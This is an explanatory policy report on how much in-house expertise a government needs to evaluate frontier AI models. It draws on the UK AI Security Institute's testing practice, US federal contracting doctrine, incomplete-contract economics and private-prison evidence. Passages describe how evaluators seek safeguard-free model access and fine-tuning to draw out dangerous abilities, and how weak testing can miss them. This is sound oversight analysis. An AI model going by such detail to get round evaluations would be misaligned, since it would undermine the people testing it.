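# How much in-house technical capacity does a state need to oversee advanced AI?

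## What a state must do to oversee advanced AI, and who can do it

A few private companies build frontier models, the artificial intelligence systems at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of those abilities could also help a person break into computer networks or make a weapon, and governments have begun to examine the models for these dangers. This work takes specialists, computing power and some cooperation from the developer. A government can maintain these resources itself, buy them or borrow them. Its in-house capacity is the public employees, tools and computing power it controls directly. How much it needs depends on what oversight involves and which parts others could do well enough.

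The main instrument for overseeing advanced AI is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards keep users away from its dangerous abilities. An evaluation can be a list of questions with a marking scheme, or a trial with human participants that runs for weeks. Before an evaluation can run, somebody has to choose which risks to test for, design the test and get access to the model. Afterwards, somebody has to interpret the result, decide what to do about it and enforce the decision.

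### One question, seven tasks

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a novice make a chemical weapon. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is a public account of how a state body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models. AISI wrote it about a year into its work, before taking its present name in February 2025. AISI's methods would apply to the chemical question roughly as follows.

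"Chemical weapons" is too broad a category to test, so choosing the risk means writing a risk model, an account of how something the AI model can do could lead to harm in the world. The account identifies the attacker, what currently stops that person, and which of those obstacles a model might remove. A novice and a trained chemist would need different kinds of help. This work requires chemists and people who know how real attackers operate, and AISI notes that it often draws on highly sensitive information about both subjects. AISI also wants to set thresholds before the test, so that everyone knows what result would count as alarming.

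Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they use harmless proxy tasks and work with domain experts to show that these present the same difficulties. The most direct test is a human uplift study, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with existing tools such as internet search. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on details such as how long participants have, whether they have a reason to try hard, and how little chemistry they know. These studies are slow and expensive, so testers also write sets of questions for the model and have a second model mark the answers against an expert's marking guide, after checking the second model's marks against human ones. AISI suggests imitating novices by taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. This work requires chemists, software engineers, and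 people who know how to run experiments on human subjects.

Testers also need sufficient access to the model. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model can do. AISI therefore wants a "helpful only" version without this training, the ability to switch off safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also wants regular technical talks with the developer's own testers. Lawyers and negotiators can obtain these things only if an engineer has told them what to ask for. The state also needs security staff, because the tester will hold a company's trade secrets and instructions for getting round its safeguards.

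To run the test well, engineers must try hard to make the model succeed. They rewrite prompts, fine-tune the model and connect it to software tools, because a determined attacker might do the same. At the time of its account, AISI was piloting three levels of effort. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something worrying, testers spent another week or two on manual work and some expert probing. The most serious cases could take several weeks and include uplift studies.

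If novices with the model finish more steps than novices without it, the people interpreting the result have to ask whether the steps they still fail would stop a real attacker. A poor score is no easier to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. AISI warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Interpreting the results takes a chemist, a statistician and a machine-learning engineer working together, and they need to know how the test was built.

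AISI thought the science too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe, so officials still have to decide what to do by weighing an uncertain danger against the drawbacks of acting. They might demand stronger safeguards, seek a delay in the release, warn the police, or do nothing. Deciding takes legal authority and political judgement, along with enough technical knowledge to question the advice they receive. Enforcement needs investigators and lawyers, and it needs the testers again, because the only way to find out whether a developer has fixed its safeguards is to attack them again.

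### Who could do the work

Public employees can hold security clearances and have no stake in the model's sales, but governments tend to be slow to build teams in new fields. Government-funded laboratories, which work for a public sponsor under long-term arrangements, offer rare skills and have closer ties to the state than ordinary suppliers do. Contractors can bring expertise quickly, but a contract can't ensure that they try hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, because no court could verify their effort. Outside auditors check the developer's safety work, but the developer usually pays them, which gives them a reason to keep it happy. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result.

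Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, tried to match providers to work for one of the seven tasks, the design of the test. They describe four ways of getting it done:

- A public institute develops the evaluation itself. This protects classified information and independence, at high cost, and does nothing to help other evaluators grow.
- The institute develops it jointly with experts on contract, which brings in specialised skill and adds the burden of coordination.
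- The institute, a foundation or a company funds third parties to work independently. More groups can then experiment and repeat each other's work, but the state sees less of how they built the test.
- The developer does it, cheaply and expertly, with a conflict of interest.

Thurnherr and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing among these, though they say there are nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the evaluation is, and how much it matters that the designer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the designer needs, what the work costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works. A government uses the criteria to identify who could do the job, then asks which of them would be fastest and sufficiently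 independent.

They reach different conclusions in their worked cases, even within one field. For a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which involves deep access to the model and possibly classified data, they conclude that public bodies should do the work in-house. For an uplift study of biological misuse that uses only unclassified information, they recommend that the state fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop verifiable tests. The chemical question about novices looks more like the uplift study, so by this reasoning much of its design could be done outside government. Two of the fifteen authors worked at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which develop evaluations. This is a reason to examine the recommendation to fund third parties more carefully, though the argument for it does not depend on who makes it.

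Thurnherr and colleagues do not weight the framework's criteria, so it provides no way to choose when the fastest candidate is also the least independent. They say that it is not detailed enough to work as an algorithm, and that the size of many AI risks remains poorly studied. More importantly, they would let a state accept a test from a developer with a conflict of interest if a public body would notice that the test did not work, but they do not say how much expertise the public body would need. In the long term, they hope governments will step back and oversee a private market in evaluations, which would make the rest of the framework depend on that same expertise.

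### What American policy reserves for public employees

The United States developed a general doctrine on this point, covering all federal work, long before frontier models existed. In 2008, amid worries that contractors were doing too much of the work that only federal employees may do, Congress told the White House budget office to define that work. The resulting *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (Office of Federal Procurement Policy, 2011) sorts work into three classes.

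An inherently governmental function is one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Agencies apply two tests. A function qualifies under the first if it involves any use of sovereign power, such as arresting a person. It qualifies under the second if it involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action among several, unless existing rules already define the range of acceptable decisions and officials retain meaningful oversight. Gathering information and giving advice normally do not qualify.

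There is no definition of functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones, only a list of examples that includes drafting policy papers, inspection services and work that gives access to confidential business information. Contractors may do such work, but agencies must first give special consideration to using their own staff. An agency that hires a contractor must limit the contractor's discretion, deal with conflicts of interest and assign enough qualified employees to oversee the work.

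A critical function is one that an agency needs to perform and keep control of its mission and operations. The rules on critical functions guard against the agency losing the ability to do its job, whereas the rules on closely associated work protect official decisions from a contractor's influence. The same work can raise both problems. Contractors may perform critical functions so long as the agency keeps "sufficient internal capability", meaning enough trained employees to understand what the agency requires, formulate alternatives, manage the contractor's product and, if the contractor defaults, keep critical operations going in-house or through another supplier. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy did not set a required number of employees. Agencies decide case by case, considering the complexity of the work, the expertise they already have and the damage a default would do.

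The letter appears to be still in force. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the Department of Veterans Affairs against it in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026), a January briefing for Congress, presents the office's definition of inherently governmental work as current. Neither source is official confirmation, and the rules around the letter are changing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026), a section of the rulebook for federal purchasing, bans contracts for inherently governmental functions and lists work that comes close to being inherently governmental. The rewritten section in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban and the list, and OMB (2026), the White House budget office, moved the wider rewrite into formal rulemaking in June. Neither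 version of the section includes a category of critical functions. The duty to keep internal capability therefore depends heavily on the letter, which is guidance that nobody can enforce in court. It is also hard to reconcile with recent Pentagon policy. An April 2025 memo that the Congressional Research Service describes made everything short of inherently governmental work a priority for privatisation.

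Critics objected from the start that "critical" could mean anything. The Lexington Institute's *New OMB Policy On Critical Functions Opens The Door To More Insourcing*, a commentary from the week the policy was published, called the definition "so broad and vague as to be highly suspect". The think tank feared that officials would use the word to take work back from private firms. The procurement office had refused to publish a list of critical functions, arguing that what is critical differs between agencies and changes over time. That argument is fair, but without a list each agency decides for itself which of its functions are critical.

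The definition is vague, but the audits point to the opposite danger from the one Lexington had in mind. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security relied increasingly between 2013 and 2018 on service contracts that might need close attention, without consistently planning for the federal staff to oversee them. Thirteen years after the letter, GAO found that Veterans Affairs had not ensured it had enough people to oversee such contracts. An agency that wants to hire can use a loose definition to justify doing so, but an overstretched agency can also use it to claim that its existing staff are enough. The most useful part is the question of default, because an agency can check whether it could carry on if the contractor left.

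The procurement office did not have AI models in mind, so placing the seven tasks in its classes is a matter of inference. For an agency whose mission includes testing frontier models, the likely result is this:

| Task | Likely class | What a contractor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to test for | Inherently governmental, as a choice of policy and priorities | Analyse possible paths to harm |
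| Designing the test | Critical | Write questions and trial plans |
| Getting access to the model | Inherently governmental where officials bind the state or use a legal power | Set up the technical connection |
| Running the test | Closely associated and critical | Most of the work, under supervision |
| Interpreting the result | Closely associated and critical | Offer a reading that officials are able to reject |
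| Deciding what follows | Inherently governmental | Set out options |
| Enforcing the decision | Inherently governmental | Inspect, with officials approving the inspection |

Interpreting test results is the hard case. If a contractor reports that a new model gives novices no meaningful help, this is formally advice, which contractors may give. But an official who cannot tell whether the contractor's engineers tested the model hard enough can only approve the report. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warned against this, writing that approval must not be a "rubber stamp" from a government "completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge". It also told agencies to consider whether a shortage of time would keep them from managing a contractor properly, in which case doing the work themselves may be the only way to stay in control. Pre-release testing seems to involve such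 a shortage, because the whole exercise gets a few weeks at most.

The doctrine covers only suppliers that an agency pays under a procurement contract, a limit that matters more for AI than for most federal work. It does not cover the developer or an auditor that the developer hires. An agency that relied on their tests would depend on outsiders at least as heavily as one that hired a contractor, but without the checks that the letter requires for contracts.

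## What incomplete-contract theory says about buying or providing a service

Economists have a theory of when a buyer should do a job itself, and it covers regulated firms as well as paid suppliers. It starts from the fact, long known to lawyers, that real contracts leave things out. An incomplete contract cannot specify in enforceable terms what each side must do in every circumstance that matters.

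Nobody can foresee everything that will happen during a contract that lasts years, and some of what people do foresee is too hard to describe precisely. Other facts are obvious to both parties but impossible to prove in court. For example, a headteacher and a cleaning firm may both know that the cleaners have stopped cleaning the corners. Quality of this kind is non-contractible, meaning that it matters to the buyer but no contract can enforce it.

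*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny 1997) points out that a government that could write a complete contract would get the same result from hiring a company as from hiring employees. This holds even if workers can hide their effort, because the government has the same trouble motivating them in both cases. Anyone who argues that in-house provision is more efficient therefore has to identify something that a contract can't cover.

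### What an owner gets

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into two types. Specific rights are those the contract spells out. Residual control rights are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and they belong to the owner of the asset. In Grossman and Hart's simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies and then sees a chance to sell more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

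The owner can charge for that decision. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be very expensive for the plant. Hold-up means using the other side's dependence in this way, once it has committed itself, to get better terms. It can do harm before anyone makes a demand, because a plant that expects hold-up may choose a site halfway between several mines, and pay more for transport, to avoid depending on one.

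The plant's owner could protect himself by buying the mine. He could then order cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refused to supply it. But if the mine's former owner stays on as manager, she needs his permission to use her ideas for running it better. He can demand a share of the gains in return, whereas she used to keep them all, so she has less reason to come up with ideas. Buying the mine also achieves little if nobody else can run it, because the manager could still hold up the plant by asking for a huge pay rise.

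*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the argument to workers who own nothing. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the others and the equipment, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers therefore have a reason to please whoever controls access to the things they work with. In the paper's example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a visiting tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the gain, 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine, so he does not learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, whom anyone could replace. He then expects half, 120, and learns the cuisine.

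### Two kinds of effort

This theory was meant to explain why one company buys another. Applied directly to government, it would imply that nationalising a prison makes officials more entrepreneurial. In *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, Hart (2003) found that hard to believe. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny had therefore left officials' efforts out of their model and focused on the person who runs the service.

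This manager agrees to provide a basic service at a fixed price and can then put effort into two things. Effort e goes into finding ways to cut costs. It saves c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by b(e). Effort i goes into innovation and adds β(i), the value of better quality minus the cost of providing it. Compared with the basic service, society gains

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

where the last two terms are the cost of the manager's effort. Quality shading means cutting cost by lowering non-contractible quality while still meeting the letter of the contract. A prison company that hires cheaper guards may be doing this. Both the manager and the government can see the effort and its effects, but neither can prove them to a court. Each also depends on the other once the work has begun, and when they negotiate a change to the contract they split the gain equally.

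If a contract could fix both kinds of effort, the two sides would choose the levels that make the total gain as large as possible, which economists call the first-best. A prime (′) marks the extra amount that one more unit of effort brings. Since a unit of effort costs one, the first-best conditions are

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

Now suppose that a contractor controls the facility. It can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps everything it saves, and the government bears the loss of quality. To profit from an improvement, however, the contractor has to persuade the government to pay more, and it gets only half the gain from that bargain. It therefore chooses

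c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The first condition no longer includes b, the damage to quality, so the contractor cuts costs too far. It also innovates less than is ideal.

If the government owns the facility, a public employee needs approval for both kinds of change. This brings b back, because the official and the employee bargain over what remains of a saving after the damage to quality. But the employee has a weak bargaining position. Once she has had an idea, other people in the organisation learn some of it, and the government could replace her and still obtain a fraction 1 − λ of its value. She can bargain only over the remaining fraction, λ, and she gets half of that:

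(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

If λ is 1, the employee is irreplaceable and innovates as much as a contractor would, but as λ approaches zero, she has almost no reason to innovate. Hart and colleagues describe λ as a measure of how weak public employees' incentives are, but a lower λ means weaker incentives.

The contractor therefore always has lower costs. Its quality may be better or worse, because its cost-cutting does more harm and its innovation does more good.

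### The trade-off in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compete. Let c = 4√e, so that each extra unit of effort saves less than the one before. Let b = θc, where θ is the share of each saving that society loses through lower quality. Hart and colleagues instead assume that the damage grows at least in proportion to effort. Tying it to savings is simpler, and their conditions still identify the best choices when θ is below 1. Let β = 4g√i, where g is the productivity of innovation, and let λ = 0.5.

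The contractor's first condition becomes 2/√e = 1, so e = 4. It saves 8 and destroys 8θ of quality. Its second condition gives i = g², which adds 4g². After subtracting the effort, the net gain is

4 − 8θ + 3g²

For the public employee, the conditions give √e = 0.5(1 − θ) and √i = 0.5g, and the net gain is

1.75[(1 − θ)² + g²]

The first-best outcome would yield 4[(1 − θ)² + g²]. The table compares a service where cost-cutting does little harm and innovation is productive with one where cost-cutting does great harm and innovation is less productive.

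| Service | Provider | Cost saved | Change in quality | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm (θ = 0.25, g = 1) | First-best | 6.00 | +6.50 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| | Contractor | 8.00 | +2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| | Public employee | 1.50 | +1.63 | 0.39 | 2.73 |
| Great harm (θ = 0.9, g = 0.5) | First-best | 0.80 | +1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| | Contractor | 8.00 | −6.20 | 4.25 | −2.45 |
| | Public employee | 0.20 | +0.32 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

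When cost-cutting does little harm, the contractor provides the service at lower cost and higher quality than the public employee. When it does great harm, the contractor puts in 4 units of effort to save 8 but destroys 7.2 of quality, leaving society worse off than with the basic service. The public employee changes very little, which is close to the best choice in this case.

When g = 1, the public employee does better than the contractor once θ exceeds about 0.63. When g = 0.5, this threshold falls to about 0.48, because there is less innovation, which is where the contractor does better. The threshold also depends heavily on λ. With g = 1, it is a third for an irreplaceable employee (λ = 1) and about 0.88 for an employee with no bargaining power (λ = 0).

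### When contracting is the better choice

Hart and colleagues prove that contracting is better if cutting costs does little damage to quality. It is also better if there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives, because then only innovation matters. They put refuse collection in the first group, since a contractor that neglects its lorries does little harm. The case for contracting is less obvious for weapons, because a badly made weapon could be a disaster. But the government can specify how the weapon must perform and test whether it does, so the contract can cover much of the quality. Innovation also matters enormously in weapons design, which favours contracting.

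In-house provision is better if the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings, provided that innovation is unimportant or public employees have almost as much reason to innovate as contractors do. Hart and colleagues thought prisons came close to meeting these conditions, especially maximum-security prisons, where contracts specify little about the quality of guards or when they may use force. For a service such as health care, where cost-cutting does great damage and innovation is also valuable, the propositions don't establish whether in-house provision or contracting is better.

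Competition can strengthen the case for contracting. If parents can judge schools and move their children, a school that lowers its quality loses money. The effect is less clear when a government buys on everyone's behalf, because it could replace a bad public manager as well as a bad contractor. The effect also depends on who chooses. Hart and colleagues thought letting convicts pick their own prisons would probably be a bad idea, because prisons might attract them by tolerating gangs and drugs.

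The model assumes an honest government. A corrupt politician can underprice the right to run a service and collect a bribe as large as the contractor's expected profit. A would-be public manager would pay no bribe for a post that somebody else could take away before work began. Corruption therefore leads to too much contracting. Patronage has the opposite effect, because politicians who reward supporters with public jobs want to keep services in-house. Hart and colleagues conclude that a reformer has to know which problem is worse in the country concerned.

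In their theory, hold-up matters most for work that changes constantly. If a company ran American foreign policy under contract, the government would have to renegotiate every time it changed its mind about a country, and the company could demand a high price. In principle the government could recover the money in advance by auctioning the contract, but there may be no bidder rich enough to pay for that future bargaining power. Contracting can also keep the government from acting quickly. It can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late.

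Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, gives another reason for keeping such work inside government. His main concern in foreign affairs is probity, the loyalty and integrity with which people carry out the state's business. Public bureaucracies offer weak financial rewards, strict procedures and secure careers, which give staff less to gain from serving somebody else's interests but look inefficient next to a private firm. Williamson holds that bureaucracy suits some kinds of work and is bad at others. His argument is strongest where a disloyal act does harm that no later payment could repair. But low pay can also drive away the people whom the state most needs, and honest officials still need the skill to do the work.

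A government that chooses to contract must also decide how much to put into one contract. Hart (2003) compares two ways of contracting for a prison: hiring one firm to build it and another to run it, or hiring a single firm for both. A builder who will not run the prison has no reason to care about running costs, and so builds the cheapest prison that the contract allows. A builder who will also run it has a reason to make it easier to run, which may mean a better building. But that builder also gains from features that save on staff and lower quality, such as an electric fence that replaces guards. Separate contracts are therefore better when the government can specify the building well but not the service, and a single contract is better in the reverse case.

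### Objections to the theory

A firm that hopes to win the next contract has a reason not to skimp on this one. Grossman and Hart left repeated dealing out of their model. They doubted that it would change the question of ownership, since a good reputation could help people cooperate whether they worked in one firm or two. The more practical difficulty for a government choosing between staff and suppliers is that the hope of renewal deters skimping only if the government discovers poor work before it renews the contract.

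A non-profit organisation with a mission may also behave differently from the contractor in the model, since no owner can keep the savings. Hart responds in his Nobel lecture that a non-profit could still spend them on higher salaries. A stronger argument for such organisations comes from Besley and Ghatak (2001). *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* shows that when everyone enjoys a project's benefit whether or not they own the project, the party that values the benefit most should own it.

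In their example, a government can spend 2 on improving a school. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares greatly about the children. If the government owns the school, the charity knows that the government will keep the improvement whatever happens, so it contributes nothing. The government would then spend 2 to gain 1, so it doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, it still needs the government's help to finish the work. The two share the total value of 6 equally, so the government spends 2 to gain 3. The charity should therefore own the school, even though the government makes the investment. A later discussion paper, *Government versus private ownership of public goods: The role of bargaining frictions*, found that when negotiation is difficult, the best owner depends on the technology as well as on who cares most.

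Another objection, which Hart's Nobel lecture attributes to the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, is that clever contracts could make ownership unnecessary. If both sides know a fact that they can't prove, their contract could require one of them to state it and let the other challenge the statement. A further offer would then reveal who was lying, and heavy fines would deter lying. Hart concedes that fully rational parties would write such contracts, but he knows of none that exist. He concluded that people are not fully rational and changed his own approach. The theory's foundations are therefore weaker than its formal models imply, but a government deciding what to buy can still assume that ownership matters, because nobody seems to write the contracts that would make it unnecessary.

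Evidence from outside prisons is mixed. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, studied ambulances in Stockholm, where patients got a public or private ambulance almost at random. The private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in the contract, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4 percent higher risk of dying within three years, which the study equates to 420 more deaths a year. The evidence suggested that the firms had saved money on the quality of their staff, which is much like the quality shading the model describes.

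By contrast, Bergman and colleagues, using data from 1990 to 2009, found that opening Swedish elderly care to private providers reduced mortality. Competition increased at the same time, and their estimate combines the effects of both changes, so the result fits the view that competition can restrain cost-cutting. It also counts against any simple rule that private firms fail whenever quality is hard to specify in a contract.

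Some critics blame failed contracts on unskilled buyers. They argue that a government that wrote better requirements could successfully contract out services that, under the theory, it should provide itself. IFN's *Procure Better*, a Swedish research project, examines this argument by studying what happened after Stockholm changed its requirements for ambulance services and its expertise in buying them.

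The model also assumes that officials have the expertise to recognise good and bad work, even when they can't prove it. If they see costs but not quality, officials will pay nothing extra for improvements, so neither provider innovates, and they will approve any cut that saves money. In the numerical example with great harm, the contractor's result falls from −2.45 to −3.2 and the public employee's from 0.46 to −0.05. The official's right to refuse bad ideas no longer helps, because the official can't tell which ideas are bad. In-house provision still does less damage, but only because the employee has little reason to cut anything.

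### Applying the model to AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the "facility" is the collection of tests, software and secure computers that evaluators use. A contract can specify how much computing power they must spend, how many experts they must hire and which methods they must try. A court could check all of these, but not whether an engineer followed up a half-successful answer or ignored it. Trying hard costs money, and a supplier that gives up early can deliver the same reassuring result as one that found nothing after a thorough search. This suggests a high θ, which favours in-house work.

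θ could even exceed 1, if saving a few weeks of an engineer's time meant missing an ability that helped someone build a weapon. Hart and colleagues exclude this case for simplicity, but their bargaining rule has an unpleasant implication for it. The government would want to pay the contractor not to make the cut, and the contractor would get half the gain from that deal. It would therefore profit from discovering harmful shortcuts that it could then agree to give up. In practice the government might not notice the shortcut, in which case the contractor would simply take it.

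The need for innovation favours using contractors. Old tests can become inadequate for new AI models, and a firm that can sell a better method has more reason to invent one than an employee who needs permission to try it. With θ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, g would have to exceed about 1.6 for the contractor to do better overall. The table used 1 for productive innovation. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured θ or g for AI evaluation, but they show that when skimping is very harmful, innovation has to be very productive to outweigh it.

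The government can decide separately whether to buy testing tools and whether to buy the testing itself. It could try out a set of questions or a piece of testing software before paying, somewhat as it could a weapon. For example, it could train a model with a known, hidden ability and see whether the tool finds it. It can't check the work of running a test on a new model this way, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A state could therefore buy tools from innovative firms and run the tests itself. Hart's work on bundling supports this split, because a firm that both designed a test and ran it for a fixed fee would gain from designing one that was cheap to run, even if it missed things.

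The scarcity of good evaluators complicates the case for in-house work. In the model, an employee whom the government can't replace has strong incentives because she can bargain for a share of what her ideas are worth. In practice, a civil servant may be on a fixed pay scale that rules out such a bargain. She would then have the weak incentives of a replaceable employee, but the state would still be worse off if she left for an AI company. Owning the tests and computers doesn't protect a government from this, just as buying the coal mine achieves little if only one person can run it.

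The theory also applies when the developer hires the auditor. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, so a law that requires an outside audit has the same weakness as a contract to buy one. It can require a report, but not effort that no court could verify. Competition between auditors might make this worse. If developers choose their own auditors, much as if convicts chose their own prisons, an auditor may win business by being easy to satisfy. An auditor chosen by the state would have less reason to be lenient, although the state would still have to judge the auditor's work.

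The state does not control the model being tested, whether it uses its own staff or hires suppliers. The developer owns the model and holds the residual control rights, so it decides on any form of access that neither the law nor an agreement settles. A government that has built a large testing team around one company's cooperation is in much the same position as the power plant beside the coal mine. It could protect itself by writing firmer terms into an agreement or by using legal powers to demand access.

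## Private prisons and the quality that contracts leave out

Hart and colleagues used prisons as the main example for their theory, and they argued largely from what the contracts said. Economists and auditors have since compared private and public prisons directly, using records of how long prisoners stay, how often they break rules and how often they attack guards. The American comparisons each have weaknesses, but they show signs of quality shading. Private prisons in Brazil seem to have avoided it.

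### What the contracts pay for

*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee 2021) describes the usual American arrangement, in which a state pays a company a fixed daily rate for each occupied bed and attaches few other conditions. Mississippi law required private beds to cost at least 10 percent less than public ones for "at least the same level and quality of service". The daily rate depended only on the type of bed, with some extra money for health costs. The private prisons had to offer drug rehabilitation and hold a professional accreditation, but the company decided most other things, including meals and guards' terms of employment. Guards in the private prisons earned about $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 in the state's own prisons.

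Payment per bed gives the company a reason to keep people longer. In Mukherjee's model, the company receives P a day for a prisoner who costs it C a day. Holding him for d days beyond the date the state would prefer takes effort that costs Md², where M measures how hard it is to delay a release. The company's gain from delay, (P − C)d − Md², is largest when

d = (P − C)/2M

A bigger profit margin therefore means longer stays, unless the state raises M, for example by checking the company's disciplinary decisions.

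Federal contracts were more demanding. DOJ OIG's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes contracts with a fixed monthly price and 29 "vital functions" the company had to perform. The Bureau of Prisons could deduct money for poor work, but some functions were as loosely defined as providing "an adequate security inspection system". The contract for one prison in Reeves County, Texas, set no minimum number of staff for its first two years because the Bureau wanted to save money. The Bureau added a minimum number of guards after a riot. Even then, the company could save money by leaving medical posts empty, because the penalties were smaller than the salaries.

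### Longer stays in Mississippi

Comparing private and public prisoners directly would be misleading because the state chooses whom to send where. Mississippi's private prisoners were younger than its public ones and had longer sentences. Mukherjee dealt with this by using sudden changes in the number of private beds as private prisons opened, expanded or closed between 1996 and 2004. The state filled new private beds within two weeks because its rules gave the cheaper beds priority. Two men with similar crimes and sentences could therefore have different chances of going to a private prison because one opened during one man's sentence and not the other's. If the openings affected time served only by changing who went to a private prison, comparing such men separates the effect of the prison from the effect of the state's choices.

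Mukherjee studied 26,593 sentences of one to six years, about a fifth of which included time in a private prison. She estimated that going to a private prison added about 90 days to the time a man served. A separate estimate of the increase was 4.8 percent of his sentence.

The likely route was conduct violations, which guards record for anything from disobedience to possessing contraband. A board of state employees decides on parole and considers a prisoner's behaviour, but not who runs his prison. About 46 percent of private prisoners had at least one violation, compared with 18 percent of public prisoners. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Mukherjee still found a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points. The evidence on violations is weaker because the records start in 2000, after most of the changes in capacity.

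Mississippi's private prisons probably didn't hand out violations to keep their beds occupied. They were nearly always full, so a company that lost one prisoner could expect another and had little to gain from keeping the first. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), Mukherjee instead blamed the high turnover of guards. She thought that new guards cited prisoners more often because they had not yet gained authority over them. If she is right, this is quality shading. The company saves on wages, the contract doesn't specify how experienced the guards must be, and the prisoner and the state are worse off. But harsher conditions could also have made prisoners behave worse, or guards in public prisons could have ignored more bad behaviour.

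The extra time did not visibly reduce crime. Mukherjee measured whether people committed a new felony within three years of release, and about a quarter did. She estimated that the rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for private prisons, but the margin of error ran from 5.7 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

Longer stays also used up much of the money the state had hoped to save. Mukherjee compared the 4.8 percent increase with the 10 percent discount and concluded that about 48 percent of the saving was lost. In her example, a three-year stay should save $15,000 but saves only $7,800. The loss could be larger, because at the $45,000 a year she assumes for a private prison, 90 extra days cost about $11,000, nearly three-quarters of the expected saving. She also cites an estimate that 90 more days in prison cost about $15,000 in lost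 wages and extra welfare payments, which would more than cancel the remaining saving.

The causal claim is less secure than the 90-day figure suggests. Mukherjee fed the changes in capacity, along with each prisoner's characteristics, into a statistical model that predicted his chance of going to a private prison. She then used that prediction, rather than the capacity changes themselves, to estimate the effect on time served. Without this extra step, her online appendix estimates that private prisoners served 672 fewer days, which is hardly believable when the average stay was 723. She argues that the extra step makes the estimate more precise, and her simulations support this, but the 672-day result is too far from zero to dismiss as noise. A different adjustment for trends over time gives 270 extra days. Simpler methods agree better with the main result. Controlling for prisoners' characteristics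 gives 85 extra days, and matching similar prisoners gives 71. It is therefore fairly clear that private prisoners served longer than similar public ones, but less clear how much of the difference the prisons caused.

### Contract prisons and federal prisons

DOJ OIG compared 14 contract prisons with 14 Bureau prisons of similar size, location and security level, using eight kinds of records from fiscal years 2011 to 2014. The contract prisons did worse on six, including contraband, lockdowns and discipline, and better on drug tests and sexual misconduct. The table gives some rates per 10,000 prisoners.

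| Measure | Contract prisons | Federal prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones confiscated, per year | 317 | 38 |
| Assaults on staff, per month | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Assaults on other prisoners, per month | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Guilty findings for serious misconduct, per month | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Positive drug tests, per month | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Deaths, per month | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Complaints by prisoners, per month | 72.6 | 121.5 |

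These figures can't establish that private management caused the problems. About 96 percent of the prisoners in contract prisons were foreign nationals, compared with an average of 12 percent in the federal prisons. The companies said their prisoners also had more gang ties, and GEO Group, which ran several of the prisons, called the comparison "apples to oranges". Some of the measures are also ambiguous, since guards who search harder find more phones. Two contract prisons accounted for 82 percent of the phones, and one of them was near a public road where people could throw phones over the fence. Even without those two, guards in the contract prisons found more than twice as many phones as those in the federal ones. The Inspector General acknowledged that it could not measure the effect of the different populations and asked the Bureau to investigate.

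Its findings about oversight do not depend on that comparison. Each contract prison had two federal monitors on site, who worked through a list of about 70 checks every month. The monitors were generalists, and none of the seven checks on health services covered whether prisoners received basic medical care. One prison had no full-time doctor for eight months, yet it passed all seven. A Bureau team with medical expertise found 11 deficiencies at the annual review, six of them repeated from the year before.

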